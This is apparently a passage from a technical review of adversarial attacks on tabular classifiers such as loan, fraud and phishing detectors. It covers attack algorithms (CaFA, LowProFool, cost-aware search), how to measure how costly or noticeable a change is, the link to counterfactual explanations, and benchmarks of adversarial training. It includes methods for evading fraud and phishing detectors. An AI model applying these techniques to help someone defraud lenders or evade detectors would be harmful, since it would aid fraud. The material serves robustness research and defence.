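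CaFA changes a row with TabPGD, a version of projected gradient descent that treats each type of column differently. It changes a numeric value in proportion to the column's range, by at most a thirtieth of that range, and rounds integers. For a categorical column, it adds up the gradients over all rounds and switches to the category with the highest total. This lets a category change in one jump, unlike in the *FraudBench* test, where the repair always restored the original. The gradient can still be wrong about the effect of the jump, as it can for a new edge in a graph.

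Numeric columns can change by at most a thirtieth of their range, so an integer column with a range of less than 30 can't change, because its limit is less than 1. The number of open accounts could easily be such a column.

An optional stage reruns the attack, each time freezing the column that contributed least to fooling the model. This leaves fewer changes that could break a rule. Finally, the Z3 solver repairs any row that breaks the mined rules. CaFA lets the solver change only the columns that the rules restrict least. It searches for the smallest number of columns that allows a valid row, up to half of them, so that the repaired row is more likely to keep fooling the model.

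This worked much better than combining PGD with a solver had in 2021. On a phishing dataset with Valiant's rules, 77.7% of CaFA's rows were valid and fooled the model before the repair, and 87.6% did afterward. Sheatsley and colleagues had reported 60% for their best attacks under the same kind of rules, so much of the robustness they attributed to constraints seems to have come from weaker attacks.

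Mining constraints with FastADC limits the size of the data, because its run time grows exponentially with the number of possible comparisons. Ben-Tov and colleagues used tables with 10 to 13 columns. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* uses CAA instead because CaFA could not handle its datasets, which have 28 to 186 columns. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared CaFA with C-PGD and MOEVA, but not with CAPGD or CAA, so their results don't show which of the newer attacks is stronger.

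Researchers still test models with CaFA. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models that classify a row by comparing it with the training rows. These models have gradients, although they are not neural networks.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried the attacks on 11 real phishing websites, editing each site's address and code by hand to match the altered row. With the best version of CaFA, they could build working pages that evaded the detector for about six of the sites. Repairing the rows with mined rules worked no better than just changing few columns. FastADC had found obvious rules, such as that an address can't contain more digits than characters, but it had missed subtler relations between the shares of different kinds of links on a page. As a result, some rows that passed every mined rule still described pages that nobody could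 build.

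## How should the cost and visibility of a change to a table row be measured?

A row can satisfy every constraint and still contain a change that costs the attacker too much or that a reviewer would notice. Most attacks use a distance to limit the size of changes, but the columns of a table have no common unit. Suppose a 41-year-old clerk who earns 30,000 a year can change one entry on a loan application: age by one year, income by 1,000, or occupation. In the lender's data, ages run from 20 to 70, with a standard deviation of 12.5. Incomes run from 0 to 500,000, but most are close together, so their standard deviation is only 10,000. Each occupation has its own one-hot column, and the old and new occupations each cover 10% of applicants. The table shows the Euclidean size of each change.

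| Change | Raw numbers | Divided by the column's range | Divided by its standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year of age | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 in income | 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| Another occupation | 1.4 | 1.4 | 4.7 |

The one-year change in age is the smallest change in the first and last columns, and the income change is the smallest in the middle one. CaFA, for example, scales numeric changes by each feature's range, so it would favor changing the income. Changing the occupation changes two one-hot entries by 1 each, which gives √2, or about 1.4. After division by the standard deviation, this change would count as about 14 if each of the two occupations covered only 1% of applicants, although a rare job isn't necessarily harder to fake.

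### Weighting columns by how closely an expert looks

Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, imagine an applicant who lies on a loan form that an expert may read. They assume that the expert mostly checks the columns that matter for the decision, such as income. Their attack, LowProFool, therefore measures the visibility of a change as

d(r) = ‖ r ∘ v ‖²

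where r holds the change in each column, v holds the columns' weights, and ∘ multiplies the two entry by entry. Suppose income has a weight of 0.9 and the number of pets has a weight of 0.1. Raising the scaled income by 0.2 gives a visibility of 0.032. Raising the scaled number of pets by 1, its whole range, gives only 0.01.

The attack uses gradient descent to minimize

L(x + r, t) + λ · ‖ r ∘ v ‖

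The first term falls as the model's prediction moves toward the attacker's target class t, and λ sets the weight given to visibility. After each step, LowProFool moves any value outside its column's range back to the nearest limit. At the end, it keeps the least visible row that fooled the model.

Ballet and colleagues compared LowProFool with DeepFool, an image attack that searches for the smallest change that crosses the model's decision boundary. Each table cell gives LowProFool's result first and DeepFool's second.

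| Data | Success (%) | Plain distance | Weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 94.0 / 100 | 0.344 / 0.210 | 0.039 / 0.076 |
| Australian credit | 96.8 / 100 | 0.710 / 0.500 | 0.210 / 0.263 |
| Credit card default | 85.6 / 99.6 | 0.061 / 0.023 | 0.002 / 0.005 |
| Lending Club loans | 94.4 / 99.6 | 0.124 / 0.107 | 0.014 / 0.024 |

Each attack did better on the distance it minimizes, so LowProFool works as designed. Whether an expert would miss its changes depends on the weights, which no expert chose. Ballet and colleagues weighted each column by the strength of its correlation with the label, because this was simple and might resemble an expert's intuition.

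I doubt LowProFool's assumption that reviewers look most closely at the columns most correlated with the outcome. A credit score may be the most important column, but the lender has little reason to suspect the applicant of changing it if it comes straight from a credit bureau. If the youngest and oldest applicants default most often, age may have almost no correlation with default, and LowProFool would treat a change to it as nearly invisible. An odd value, such as 30 pets, can also attract attention in a column that hardly matters. The assumption is more plausible for income, which is important, easy to misstate and possible to check against a payslip.

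The method also doesn't solve the problem of the clerk's occupation, since Ballet and colleagues dropped all categorical columns without a natural order.

On the credit card data, the average weighted change was 5.9% of the distance from a row to its nearest neighbor in the data. On the Australian data, it was almost four times that distance, so the altered row was typically further from the original than the nearest other real customer was.

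### Checking whether the row looks typical

*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) evaluates attacks with four measures that need no expert weights. For all four, lower values are better for the attacker.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Proximity | The Euclidean distance between the original row and the altered one |
| Sparsity | The share of columns that changed |
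| Deviation | The share of altered rows that are statistical outliers |
| Sensitivity | The sum of the changes in numeric columns, each divided by the column's standard deviation |

Sensitivity penalizes changes to columns whose values are usually close together. If two scaled columns have standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.2, a change of 0.1 adds 5 to the sum for the first column and 0.5 for the second. LowProFool did about as badly on this measure as attacks that ignore visibility, probably because its weights don't depend on how spread out a column's values are. Overall, LowProFool was the most perceptible of the three attacks without a fixed budget.

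Only deviation compares the altered row with the rest of the data. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes correlations between columns into account:

D² = (x′ − μ)ᵀ · Σ⁻¹ · (x′ − μ)

Here x′ is the altered row, μ is the average row, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the columns vary together. Suppose income and loan amount have a correlation of 0.9. An applicant one standard deviation above average on both has a D² of about 1.05, while one who is a standard deviation above on income and a standard deviation below on the loan has a D² of 20. With two columns, the usual 5% threshold is 5.99, so the second applicant's row is an outlier even though neither value is unusual by itself.

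The region where genuine rows lie is often called the data manifold, and this test approximates it with a single ellipse, which can fit badly. If a bank's customers are all either about 20 or about 70 years old, the test treats a 45-year-old as typical. A model that learns the shape of the data, like the diffusion model in CARDIFF, could in principle do better. One-hot columns cause another problem. The entries for each categorical feature always add up to 1, so the covariance matrix has no inverse and the test needs a workaround.

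### Success and subtlety in TabAttackBench

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) used the four measures to compare five attacks on four models and 11 datasets. The figures here come from the final version, published in *Expert Systems with Applications* in 2026. The attacker has full access to the model and succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class.

Three of the attacks, FGSM, BIM and PGD, can change each column by at most a fixed amount. FGSM takes one gradient step, while BIM and PGD take several. The other two, DeepFool and C&W, search for the smallest change that fools the model. C&W does this by minimizing the sum of the distance from the original row and a penalty for failing to fool the model. The table shows results for one neural network on Adult, a census dataset.

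| Attack | Success (%) | Proximity | Outliers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 22.2 | 0.72 | 20.4 |
| FGSM | 89.7 | 0.64 | 96.6 |
| PGD | 86.9 | 1.36 | 94.1 |
| C&W | 30.6 | 0.13 | 13.9 |
| DeepFool | 97.5 | 0.30 | 19.9 |

The success rates seem to include rows that the model already got wrong. This model's error rate without an attack was 20.1%, so random noise added only about two percentage points and C&W about ten.

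Across the benchmark, FGSM, BIM and PGD usually fooled the models but made conspicuous changes, C&W made small changes that often failed, and DeepFool tended to succeed with inconspicuous changes. He and colleagues also correlated success with visibility across datasets and models. They found a positive correlation for every attack except DeepFool and conclude that the trade-off depends on the attack. But these correlations mix easily fooled models with robust ones, so they don't show how much less often an attack would fool a given model if it made smaller changes.

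The comparison also favored DeepFool because it stops once it crosses the decision boundary, while the fixed-budget attacks could move every number by 30% of its range even when a smaller change would have worked. On Higgs, a physics dataset, a 7% budget was enough for these attacks to reach their highest success rate. Against logistic regression on that dataset, FGSM with the 30% budget moved rows by 1.29 on average and DeepFool by 0.014, and both succeeded every time. Cutting FGSM's budget to 7% would reduce its distance to about 0.3, which is still some 20 times DeepFool's, compared with about 90 times in the benchmark.

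I am more skeptical of the overall score, which is the harmonic mean of the four measures after scaling:

score = 4 / ( 1/proximity + 1/sparsity + 1/deviation + 1/sensitivity )

The smallest value dominates a harmonic mean, so an attack can get a good score by doing well on one measure and badly on the rest. On Adult, FGSM turned 73% of rows into outliers for another neural network, compared with 23% for random noise, and its sensitivity was 13 times as high. It still got the better score, 0.040 compared with 0.045, because it changed only 5% of the encoded columns. (The published scores are about a quarter of what the formula gives, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

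Even the share of changed columns is uncertain. According to the paper's text, almost no columns changed in one test of C&W, but in the full results the share is 99.9% and the average distance is 0.0000. Perhaps one calculation counted tiny rounding differences as changes and the other ignored them.

None of the four measures shows whether a row is possible. Adult has six numeric columns and eight categorical ones, which one-hot encoding turns into 99. Changing a category alters two encoded columns, so a valid row can differ from the original in at most 6 + 16 = 22. PGD changed about 55, so many of its rows can't describe a person. An example from He and colleagues of a "minor yet realistic" change raises a loan from 2,384 to 4,606 marks and its term from 24 to 31.3 months. A lender that had seen the original application would surely notice that the loan had almost doubled.

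### Charging the attacker money

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, measure a change by what it costs the attacker. There is no natural distance between an Android phone and an iPhone, but a fraudster who needs to switch devices has to pay for it. Their total cost is the sum of the costs for each column, and the attacker has a budget ε:

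c(x, x′) = Σᵢ cᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) ≤ ε

The cost of a change can depend on its direction, whereas a distance is the same in both directions. A spammer can open a new Twitter account for free but has to buy an older one.

A fixed budget still treats all successful attacks as equally valuable. Suppose the budget is $30, and a fraudster can get a $15 payment past the detector by spending $20 on a different card. The attack is cheap enough to count as a success, but he loses $5. Another change costs $40 and gets a $2,000 payment through. The budget rules it out, even though he would make $1,960. Kireev and colleagues therefore also consider an attacker who goes ahead only if

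g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

where g is the gain from a successful attack and τ is the smallest profit he will accept. With τ at zero, he makes the second attack and skips the first.

The same calculation can include visibility. Suppose a change costs $20 and gets a $100 payment past the model, but there is a 30% chance that a reviewer will block the payment and close an account worth $200. Before the cost of the change, the expected gain is 0.7 · 100 − 0.3 · 200, or $10. After subtracting the $20 cost, the attacker loses $10 on average. Without the reviewer, the attacker would make $80.

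To find affordable attacks, Kireev and colleagues treat the possible rows as a graph. Two rows are linked if they differ in one column, and the link's weight is the cost of that change. The search starts at the original row and repeatedly chooses the change with the largest value of

(increase in the model's score for the wanted class) / (cost of the change)

The search stops when the prediction flips or no affordable change is left. Suppose a new email address raises the score from 0.30 to 0.36 for $2, and a different card raises it to 0.55 for $20. The email address raises the score by 0.03 per dollar and the card by 0.0125, so the search picks the address first. Getting past 0.5 still requires the card, so the attack costs $22, when the card alone would have been enough for $20.

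The faster search's median attack cost no more than that of a slower search that finds the cheapest attack. Its average attack cost 1.8 times as much, and a few cost over 100 times as much. The faster search needs only the model's scores, so it also works on decision trees. It tries numeric values only at fixed intervals, so it may miss cheaper ones in between.

The table shows the percentage of correctly classified rows for which the search found a successful attack, averaged over three kinds of model. The two fixed limits were 10 and 30 for the payments, and 1,000 and 10,000 for the Twitter accounts.

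| Limit on the attacker's cost | Online payments | Twitter bots |
|---|---|---|
| Lower fixed limit | 45.3 | 80.2 |
| Higher fixed limit | 56.6 | 85.4 |
| No more than the gain | 56.2 | 21.6 |
| No limit | 68.2 | 87.0 |

Nearly all the disguises that the search found for Twitter accounts were within the lower fixed limit, but most cost more than they would earn. A test with a fixed budget would greatly overstate how vulnerable this detector is to someone who wants to make money. For the payments, the limit based on gain made much less difference. The average profit per attack was between about $10 and $125, depending on the model.

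On a dataset of home loans, the average profit was between $400,000 and $600,000. This figure probably counts the whole loan as gain, which would be right for a fraudster who never repays it but not for an ordinary applicant.

The results depend on prices that the researchers had to estimate. A defender only needs to know the least that each change could cost. If a model is safe from an attacker who pays $10 for a card, it is also safe from one who pays $15. The protection fails if someone finds a way to buy cards for less than $10.

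Kireev and colleagues also avoided columns that depend on each other, so their experiments don't cover cases like the loan installment. They don't require the correct label to stay the same after a change. This hardly matters for a bot that buys likes, because it is still a bot. But we can't tell from cost alone whether a loan applicant faked a higher income or worked to earn it.

### When a person sees the row

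Visibility matters only if someone looks at the row. Many automated decisions involve no human reader. Where analysts review only the cases a model flags, as in the Nash-Detect experiments, an attack that evades the model also evades the analysts. A subtle change is more useful against checks that don't depend on the model's score, such as a loan officer who reads every large application, a random audit, or an investigation after a default.

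Visibility also depends on what the reviewer can compare the row with. A loan officer who sees only the altered application can't tell how far it is from the original, so proximity and sparsity have little to do with what he notices. He can only judge whether the values fit together and match the applicant's documents. The 2025 version of *TabAttackBench* states that changes to table values "can be easily spotted", which may be true if the lender has last year's application or a tax record.

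Ballet and colleagues used correlations in place of an expert, He and colleagues calculated their four measures from the data, and Kireev and colleagues suggested including the risk of detection in the cost but did not measure it. None of the three papers reports a test in which people tried to pick out altered rows. Such a test would also have to count false alarms, because genuine applicants can look odd. On the Adult dataset, the outlier test flagged about 16% of rows even when the attack had left them essentially unchanged.

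## Is an adversarial example the same thing as a counterfactual explanation?

Suppose a lender rejects an applicant and tells him that he would have got the loan if he had earned 2,000 more a year. This is a counterfactual explanation, which explains a decision by showing a similar input that would have received a different one. An attacker looking for the smallest change that fools the lender's model could find the same input, and would then claim to earn 2,000 more than he does.

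Because of this overlap, an attack's success rate may overstate how often the model fails. The rate counts every such row as a failure, but if the applicant really does earn more, approving him may be the right decision.

### Two searches for the same row

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed these explanations for automated decisions. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, or find out what to change for a better result. Their method searches for a row x′ with

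min over x′ of max over λ of λ·( f(x′) − y′ )² + d(x, x′)

where x is the person's row, f is the model's score, y′ is the score he needs and d is a distance. In practice, the search raises λ step by step until the score is close enough to y′. The DeepFool attack minimizes the size of the change δ:

min over δ of ‖δ‖, such that sign f(x + δ) ≠ sign f(x)

On a linear model, the two searches can give the same answer. Suppose the lender's score is 3a + 4b − 20, where a is the number of years at the current address and b is the yearly income in tens of thousands. The lender approves scores above zero. An applicant with one year and an income of 30,000 has the row (1, 3) and a score of −5. The shortest way to the boundary is in the direction of the weights (3, 4). A full step of (3, 4) would raise the score by 25, so a fifth of it is enough:

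(1, 3) + 5/25 · (3, 4) = (1.6, 3.8)

The change is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. DeepFool finds it in one step. With squared Euclidean distance, the search by Wachter and colleagues goes 25λ / (1 + 25λ) of the way, which is 96% at λ = 1 and 99.6% at λ = 10. Both searches then need a tiny extra step to get the loan approved.

A different distance gives a different row. If d is the sum of the changes, raising only the income, to 42,500, gives the smallest d. Wachter and colleagues prefer a distance of this kind, with the change in each column divided by that column's typical spread, because explanations that change few columns are easier for people to understand. But an attacker can use the same distance.

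### How closely the methods agree

*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compares counterfactual methods and adversarial attacks mathematically. For a linear score, the counterfactual method of Wachter and colleagues and the DeepFool and C&W attacks all move the row in the direction of the weights and differ only in how far they move it. They produce the same result if Wachter's target score is exactly on the boundary and C&W puts enough weight on fooling the model. If the target is a safer score of 2.5 in the loan example, the counterfactual method moves the row by 1.5 instead of 1.

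The proof by Pawelczyk and colleagues needs one correction. They put the weight λ on the distance instead of on the score and give a value of λ at which the methods should agree exactly, but their calculation leaves out a factor of 1/λ. In the loan example, their value would give a score of −0.2, just short of approval. The agreement becomes exact only as λ approaches zero, but the general result still holds.

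For neural networks, the analysis treats the model as linear near the row and gives upper limits on how far apart the two methods' rows can be. No pair of rows in the experiments exceeded these limits, though on the Adult census data the limits were much larger than the actual distances.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method, with NAE, an attack. Both use a generative model that turns short codes into realistic rows, and both search for the nearest code whose row gets a different decision. Their objectives are identical if they use the same generative model and can change every column, which follows almost directly from the definitions. The original methods, however, use different types of generative model.

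The experiments used the Adult dataset, German credit applications, and COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. The table shows how well an explanation method and an attack agreed on the ranking of column changes for a neural network. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Attack | Adult, Wachter | Adult, C-CHVAE | COMPAS, Wachter | COMPAS, C-CHVAE |
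|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| DeepFool | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| NAE | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Explanation methods and attacks agreed closely when both used gradients or both used a generative model, but less closely when one used gradients and the other a generative model. So the search technique seems to matter more than whether a method was designed to explain a decision or attack a model.

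However, these correlations ignore the size of the changes, so a change twice as large in the same direction would still score 1. The experiments also made agreement more likely, because all methods used Euclidean distance and could change every column, even age and race, and C-CHVAE and NAE shared a generative model. This makes the comparison fair, but it removes the restrictions that developers often add to make explanations useful. The results show that the basic algorithms are similar, but they don't show that a careful lender's explanations would look like attacks.

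### Few changes, possible changes, meaningful changes

Wachter and colleagues knew that their method resembled attacks on images, but saw two differences. Most attacks make tiny changes to many pixels, while a useful explanation changes only a few columns. Attacked images also tend to lie slightly outside the range of real images, while a counterfactual should describe a possible world.

Their experiments show that a counterfactual search can produce impossible rows too. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades (GPA) and an entrance exam score. For one Black student, the network predicted a score of −0.77, where 0 is average. The table shows three answers to the question of what would have raised her predicted score to average. The data code race as 0 for white and 1 for Black.

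| Row | GPA | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.3 | 28.0 | 1 |
| Euclidean distance | 3.5 | 28.1 | −0.3 |
| Euclidean distance, race 0 or 1 | 5.3 | 28.9 | 0 |
| Sum of scaled changes, race 0 or 1 | 3.3 | 33.5 | 0 |

A race of −0.3 is meaningless, and a GPA of 5.3 is above the usual maximum of 4. The last row makes sense, but the student can't change her race. The row is still useful to her as evidence that the prediction depends on race, which may be grounds to contest the prediction. An explanation can therefore serve one of the three purposes and be useless for another.

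Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both proposed differences. They point to an attack that fools image classifiers by changing a single pixel, and to altered images that still work after being printed and photographed. Attacks on tabular data can also change few columns and satisfy every feasibility constraint.

In their own view, the difference lies in meaning. A sentence about income explains a decision because people know what income is and can judge whether it should matter, but a sentence about the redness of one pixel explains nothing, even if the same calculation produced it. This helps explain why researchers mostly use the method to explain decisions based on tabular data and to attack image models.

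In tabular data, adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations can't be distinguished by whether their changes are meaningful to people, because both change columns that people understand. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, imagines an applicant who gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. "You would have got the loan with two more pets" is easy to understand and explains what is wrong with the model, but a dishonest applicant could also use it to decide what to write on the form.

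### Does the model have to be wrong?

Freiesleben argues that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. For example, a loan model that is always right still has counterfactuals, because some applicants should get a loan and others should not, so each applicant has a nearest row that gets the opposite decision. But the model has no adversarial examples, because it never misclassifies a row.

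He also sees a less important difference, which is how close each must be to the original row. An adversarial example only has to be close, but a counterfactual has to be the closest row with a different decision. Otherwise the counterfactual may include changes that had no effect on the decision. If the applicant only needs a higher income, an explanation that also changes the applicant's gender would wrongly suggest that gender mattered.

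The misclassification requirement is hard to apply to loans. Suppose an applicant's real chance of repaying depends only on income, and the log-odds are 4b − 15. At an income of 30,000 they are −3, a chance of about 5%. For the row (1.6, 3.8) they are 0.2, or about 55%. If the lender wants to approve everyone who is more likely than not to repay, approving this row is correct. But if the log-odds are 4b − 16, the chance is 31%, and the same row is an adversarial example. The row is the nearest counterfactual in both cases, and we can't tell from the row or the model which case is true.

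The lender can't easily find out, because it sees repayments only on the loans it grants. Browne and Swift go further and argue that a loan decision has no independent truth outside the decision itself. This seems too strong if the question is whether someone will repay, which a lender can at least observe for approved loans, but it is more plausible if the question is who deserves a loan. Freiesleben's definition requires a true label, so if Browne and Swift were right, lending could have no adversarial examples, not even the invented pets.

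Freiesleben's formal definition also assigns the true label to the row, but different people can submit the same row. Here are four ways an applicant could reach (1.6, 3.8).

| How he gets there | What happens to the loan | Was approval a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| He really earns more | He repays | No |
| He really earns more | He defaults | Yes |
| He lies about his income | He repays | No |
| He lies about his income | He defaults | Yes |

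In the second case, the model makes a mistake although nobody deceived it. In the third, the applicant deceives the lender but the decision turns out to be right. Misclassification and deception are therefore separate questions. A test of the model's accuracy should count the first, while a fraud department also has to care about the second. (One default doesn't prove that the lender misjudged the odds, but it is the only outcome the lender sees.)

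When the true label is unknown, Freiesleben suggests defining an adversarial example as a small change that flips the prediction through columns with no causal effect on the real outcome. For example, a lender can know that owning two more pets won't make an applicant more likely to repay, even without knowing whether the applicant will repay. Complete causal models are very hard to build, as he acknowledges, but partial knowledge like this may be enough to identify some attacks.

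### Improving the applicant or only the score

Research on algorithmic recourse studies what people can do to get a better decision. Some methods, such as that of Ustun and colleagues (2019), suggest changes only to columns the person can influence. But an action can raise the score without making the person more likely to repay. The table shows three ways to reach the lender's boundary, again assuming the real log-odds of repaying are 4b − 15.

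| Change | New row | Log-odds of repaying |
|---|---|---|
| Both columns | (1.6, 3.8) | 0.2 |
| Income only | (1, 4.25) | 2 |
| Address only | (2.67, 3) | −3 |

In the last row, the applicant stays at the same address for another 20 months. He does nothing dishonest, but his chance of repaying is still about 5%. Perhaps the model uses this column because reliable borrowers tend to move less often, but staying put doesn't make him more reliable. If the lender gives him this advice, it helps him get a loan he probably can't repay. Neither the counterfactual objective nor the attack objective includes a test of whether a change improves his chance of repaying.

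Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causal relations out of their counterfactual explanations. They argue that accurate causal models are difficult to build, and that people can use explanations without causal models to check their data for errors. Leaving out causal relations is reasonable when someone wants to contest a decision, but it makes the explanations less suitable as advice, because they assume that all other columns stay the same, even those that depend on the changed ones.

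Advice can also go out of date. Freiesleben points out that by the time an applicant has raised his salary, he may be five years older or the lender may use a different algorithm. Suppose the new score is 3a + 4b − 21. The row (1.6, 3.8) scores −1, so the lender rejects him again. If he had aimed for an old score of 2.5, he would have reached (1.9, 4.2), which still passes with a score of 1.5.

An attacker who uses a surrogate has the same problem, because the real model's boundary may be somewhere else. Freiesleben says that adversarial examples further past the boundary transfer better between models. Reliable advice and a reliable transfer attack therefore both need a row further past the boundary than the nearest one. Such advice is not a counterfactual by Freiesleben's strict definition. Wachter and colleagues are less strict, and often recommend giving people several different options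 rather than only the nearest.

### What an explanation reveals to an attacker

Lenders have reason to keep their models secret, partly so that applicants can't manipulate them. Wachter and colleagues designed counterfactual explanations to reveal very little about the model, but how much they reveal depends on the model and the distance measure.

For a linear model, the exact nearest row by Euclidean distance reveals the whole boundary. In the loan example, the change of (0.6, 0.8) points in the same direction as the weights, and the new row lies on the boundary. Anyone who knows both rows can work out that the boundary is 3a + 4b = 20.

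An explanation that changes only the income reveals less. The first applicant learns that he would need 42,500, which gives one point on the boundary, (1, 4.25). Suppose another applicant, who has lived at his address for four years and earns 10,000, learns that he would need 20,000. This gives a second point, (4, 2), so the two can draw the line if they compare their letters. For a linear model with 50 columns, they would need 50 suitable letters. A neural network has a curved boundary, so an attacker would usually need more letters, but he could use them to help train a surrogate.

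A search like MOEVA needs thousands of queries to find a row that the model approves, but a single counterfactual letter gives the applicant one without any queries. He can use it only if he can fake the change, which is difficult for an income that the lender checks against payslips but easy for the number of pets.

Freiesleben cites 2019 work by Sokol and Flach warning that counterfactuals can disclose too much, but his own paper is conceptual and doesn't measure the risk. Withholding explanations would leave the weakness in place, since an applicant could still guess that pets matter or hear it from someone else. If the lender removes the pets column from the model, inventing pets no longer works, and the lender can still explain its decisions.

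## How robust are tabular models, and how much does adversarial training help?

A lender can drop a column that applicants fake easily, such as the number of pets, but it can hardly drop income. For the columns it keeps, the best-supported defense is adversarial training, which works much as it does for graphs. For each training row xᵢ, the attack searches a set B(xᵢ) of rows that satisfy the feasibility constraints and lie within a distance ε of the original. Suppose the borrower in the earlier loan example defaulted. The attack looks for the version of the loan that the model rates safest, perhaps one with a 60-month term and the lower installment that goes with it. The defender labels this version "default" as well and adjusts the weights so that the model classifies it correctly. Then the attack searches again, because a different change may work against the new weights.

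In adversarial training, an altered row keeps its old label even if the change, such as a lower loan installment, would have helped the borrower repay. This makes the model rely less on columns that are easy to change, including those that carry useful information.

### Five datasets and five networks

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran the largest test of this defense in *Tabular Bench*. They found only five public, real datasets with two classes and known relations between columns.

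| Data | Rows | Columns | Constraints | Class the attacker wants to escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | 198,128 | 756 | 360 | Botnet connections |
| Loans | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 | Loans to reject |
| Malware | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 | Malicious programs |
| Phishing | 11,430 | 63 | 14 | Phishing addresses |
| Intensive care | 91,713 | 186 | 31 | Patients who died |

The loan data contain only loans that Lending Club approved. The "loans to reject" are those that the borrowers failed to repay.

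The benchmark covers five neural networks for tables. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, which lets a network focus on different columns in different rows. STG learns which columns to switch off, RLN learns how strongly to penalize each of its weights, and VIME is first trained to fill in hidden values. Simonetto and colleagues trained each network normally and adversarially, on real data alone or with one of six kinds of synthetic rows added, for a total of 70 models per dataset.

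The attacker uses CAA, which combines a gradient attack with a genetic search, and can move a row by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5. Invalid rows count as failed attacks, as in the earlier tests of CAA.

### How much adversarial training helped

Each cell shows percent accuracy before and after the attack for models trained without synthetic rows. Both are measured only on the class the attacker wants to escape.

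| Data | Training | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | Standard | 95.3 → 95.3 | 97.8 → 94.1 | 95.1 → 40.8 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 96.0 → 0.0 |
| | Adversarial | 95.3 → 95.3 | 97.3 → 97.1 | 95.1 → 94.0 | 95.1 → 95.1 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| Loans | Standard | 69.5 → 7.9 | 68.3 → 0.0 | 67.0 → 2.4 | 66.4 → 53.6 | 67.4 → 0.4 |
| | Adversarial | 73.9 → 70.3 | 69.5 → 63.0 | 65.5 → 10.4 | 15.6 → 12.1 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
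| Malware | Standard | 95.0 → 94.0 | 95.0 → 94.0 | 95.0 → 95.0 | 93.0 → 93.0 | 99.0 → 97.0 |
| | Adversarial | 95.0 → 95.0 | 96.0 → 96.0 | 92.0 → 92.0 | 93.0 → 93.0 | 99.0 → 99.0 |
| Phishing | Standard | 93.6 → 8.9 | 94.4 → 10.8 | 92.5 → 49.5 | 93.3 → 58.0 | 93.4 → 11.0 |
| | Adversarial | 93.9 → 56.7 | 95.2 → 56.2 | 93.4 → 69.8 | 94.3 → 90.0 | 99.5 → 91.8 |
| Intensive care | Standard | 75.5 → 45.9 | 77.5 → 60.9 | 72.3 → 50.3 | 77.7 → 50.3 | 79.8 → 5.3 |
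| | Adversarial | 77.3 → 65.1 | 78.0 → 66.6 | 72.1 → 52.1 | 62.6 → 45.2 | 98.4 → 58.4 |

Adversarial training had its clearest success with RLN on the loan data. Without it, the attack made RLN classify every bad loan as good. With it, RLN still identified 63.0% of the bad loans under attack, and its overall accuracy on unattacked loans fell only from 64.1% to 62.8%.

Adversarial training raised robust accuracy in 18 of the 25 combinations, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in five, although Simonetto and colleagues write that it helped in all cases. The largest fall was for STG on the loan data, from 53.6% to 12.1%. Most of that drop occurred before any attack, because the retrained STG approved nearly everyone and caught only 15.6% of bad loans. The attack then got about a fifth of those caught loans past the model, about the same share as with standard training.

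TabNet has the opposite problem on the phishing data. After adversarial training, its robust accuracy of 91.8% is the highest in that row, but its accuracy without an attack fell from 94.6% to 70.0%. The published recall and accuracy imply that the retrained TabNet flagged about 59% of legitimate addresses, up from about 5%. For STG, that share rose from about 9% to 22%. A model that flags everything would score 100% on this measure of robustness, so a fair comparison would set every model to the same rate of false alarms.

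The table's figure of 50.3% for STG on the intensive-care data is probably a misprint. It is identical to VIME's figure, and *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* later reports 63.6% for the same model. If 63.6% is right, STG was the most robust network under standard training, or tied for most robust, on every dataset except malware.

Adversarial training changed that ranking. TabTransformer and RLN became the most robust models on the loan and intensive-care data but were the least robust on the phishing data. Adversarial training did not lower either network's robust accuracy on any dataset.

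Under standard training, clean accuracy was a poor guide to robustness. On the loan data, the correlation between the two across models was 0.15. It rose to 0.76 with adversarial training, but part of the increase may reflect false alarms, since a model that flags more rows tends to score higher on both measures.

### Adding synthetic rows

An adversarially trained model can overfit to the attacked versions of a small set of rows, so Simonetto and colleagues also trained on synthetic rows. Five of their six sources are generative models. The sixth, Cutmix, combines half the columns of one real row with the remaining columns of another real row from the same class. Each training batch contains equal numbers of real and synthetic rows, and the attack alters half of each kind.

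The effect of adding synthetic rows to adversarial training depended on the network. On the loan data, VIME's robust accuracy was 10.4% with adversarial training alone and between 52.9% and 76.8% with synthetic rows, depending on their source. For RLN, five of the six sources lowered robust accuracy, in the worst case from 63.0% to 32.0%.

No source of synthetic rows was best for adversarial training in all 20 combinations of dataset and network. Cutmix was best in seven, although it can create rows that pair one loan's term with another's installment. In four combinations, adversarial training worked best without synthetic rows.

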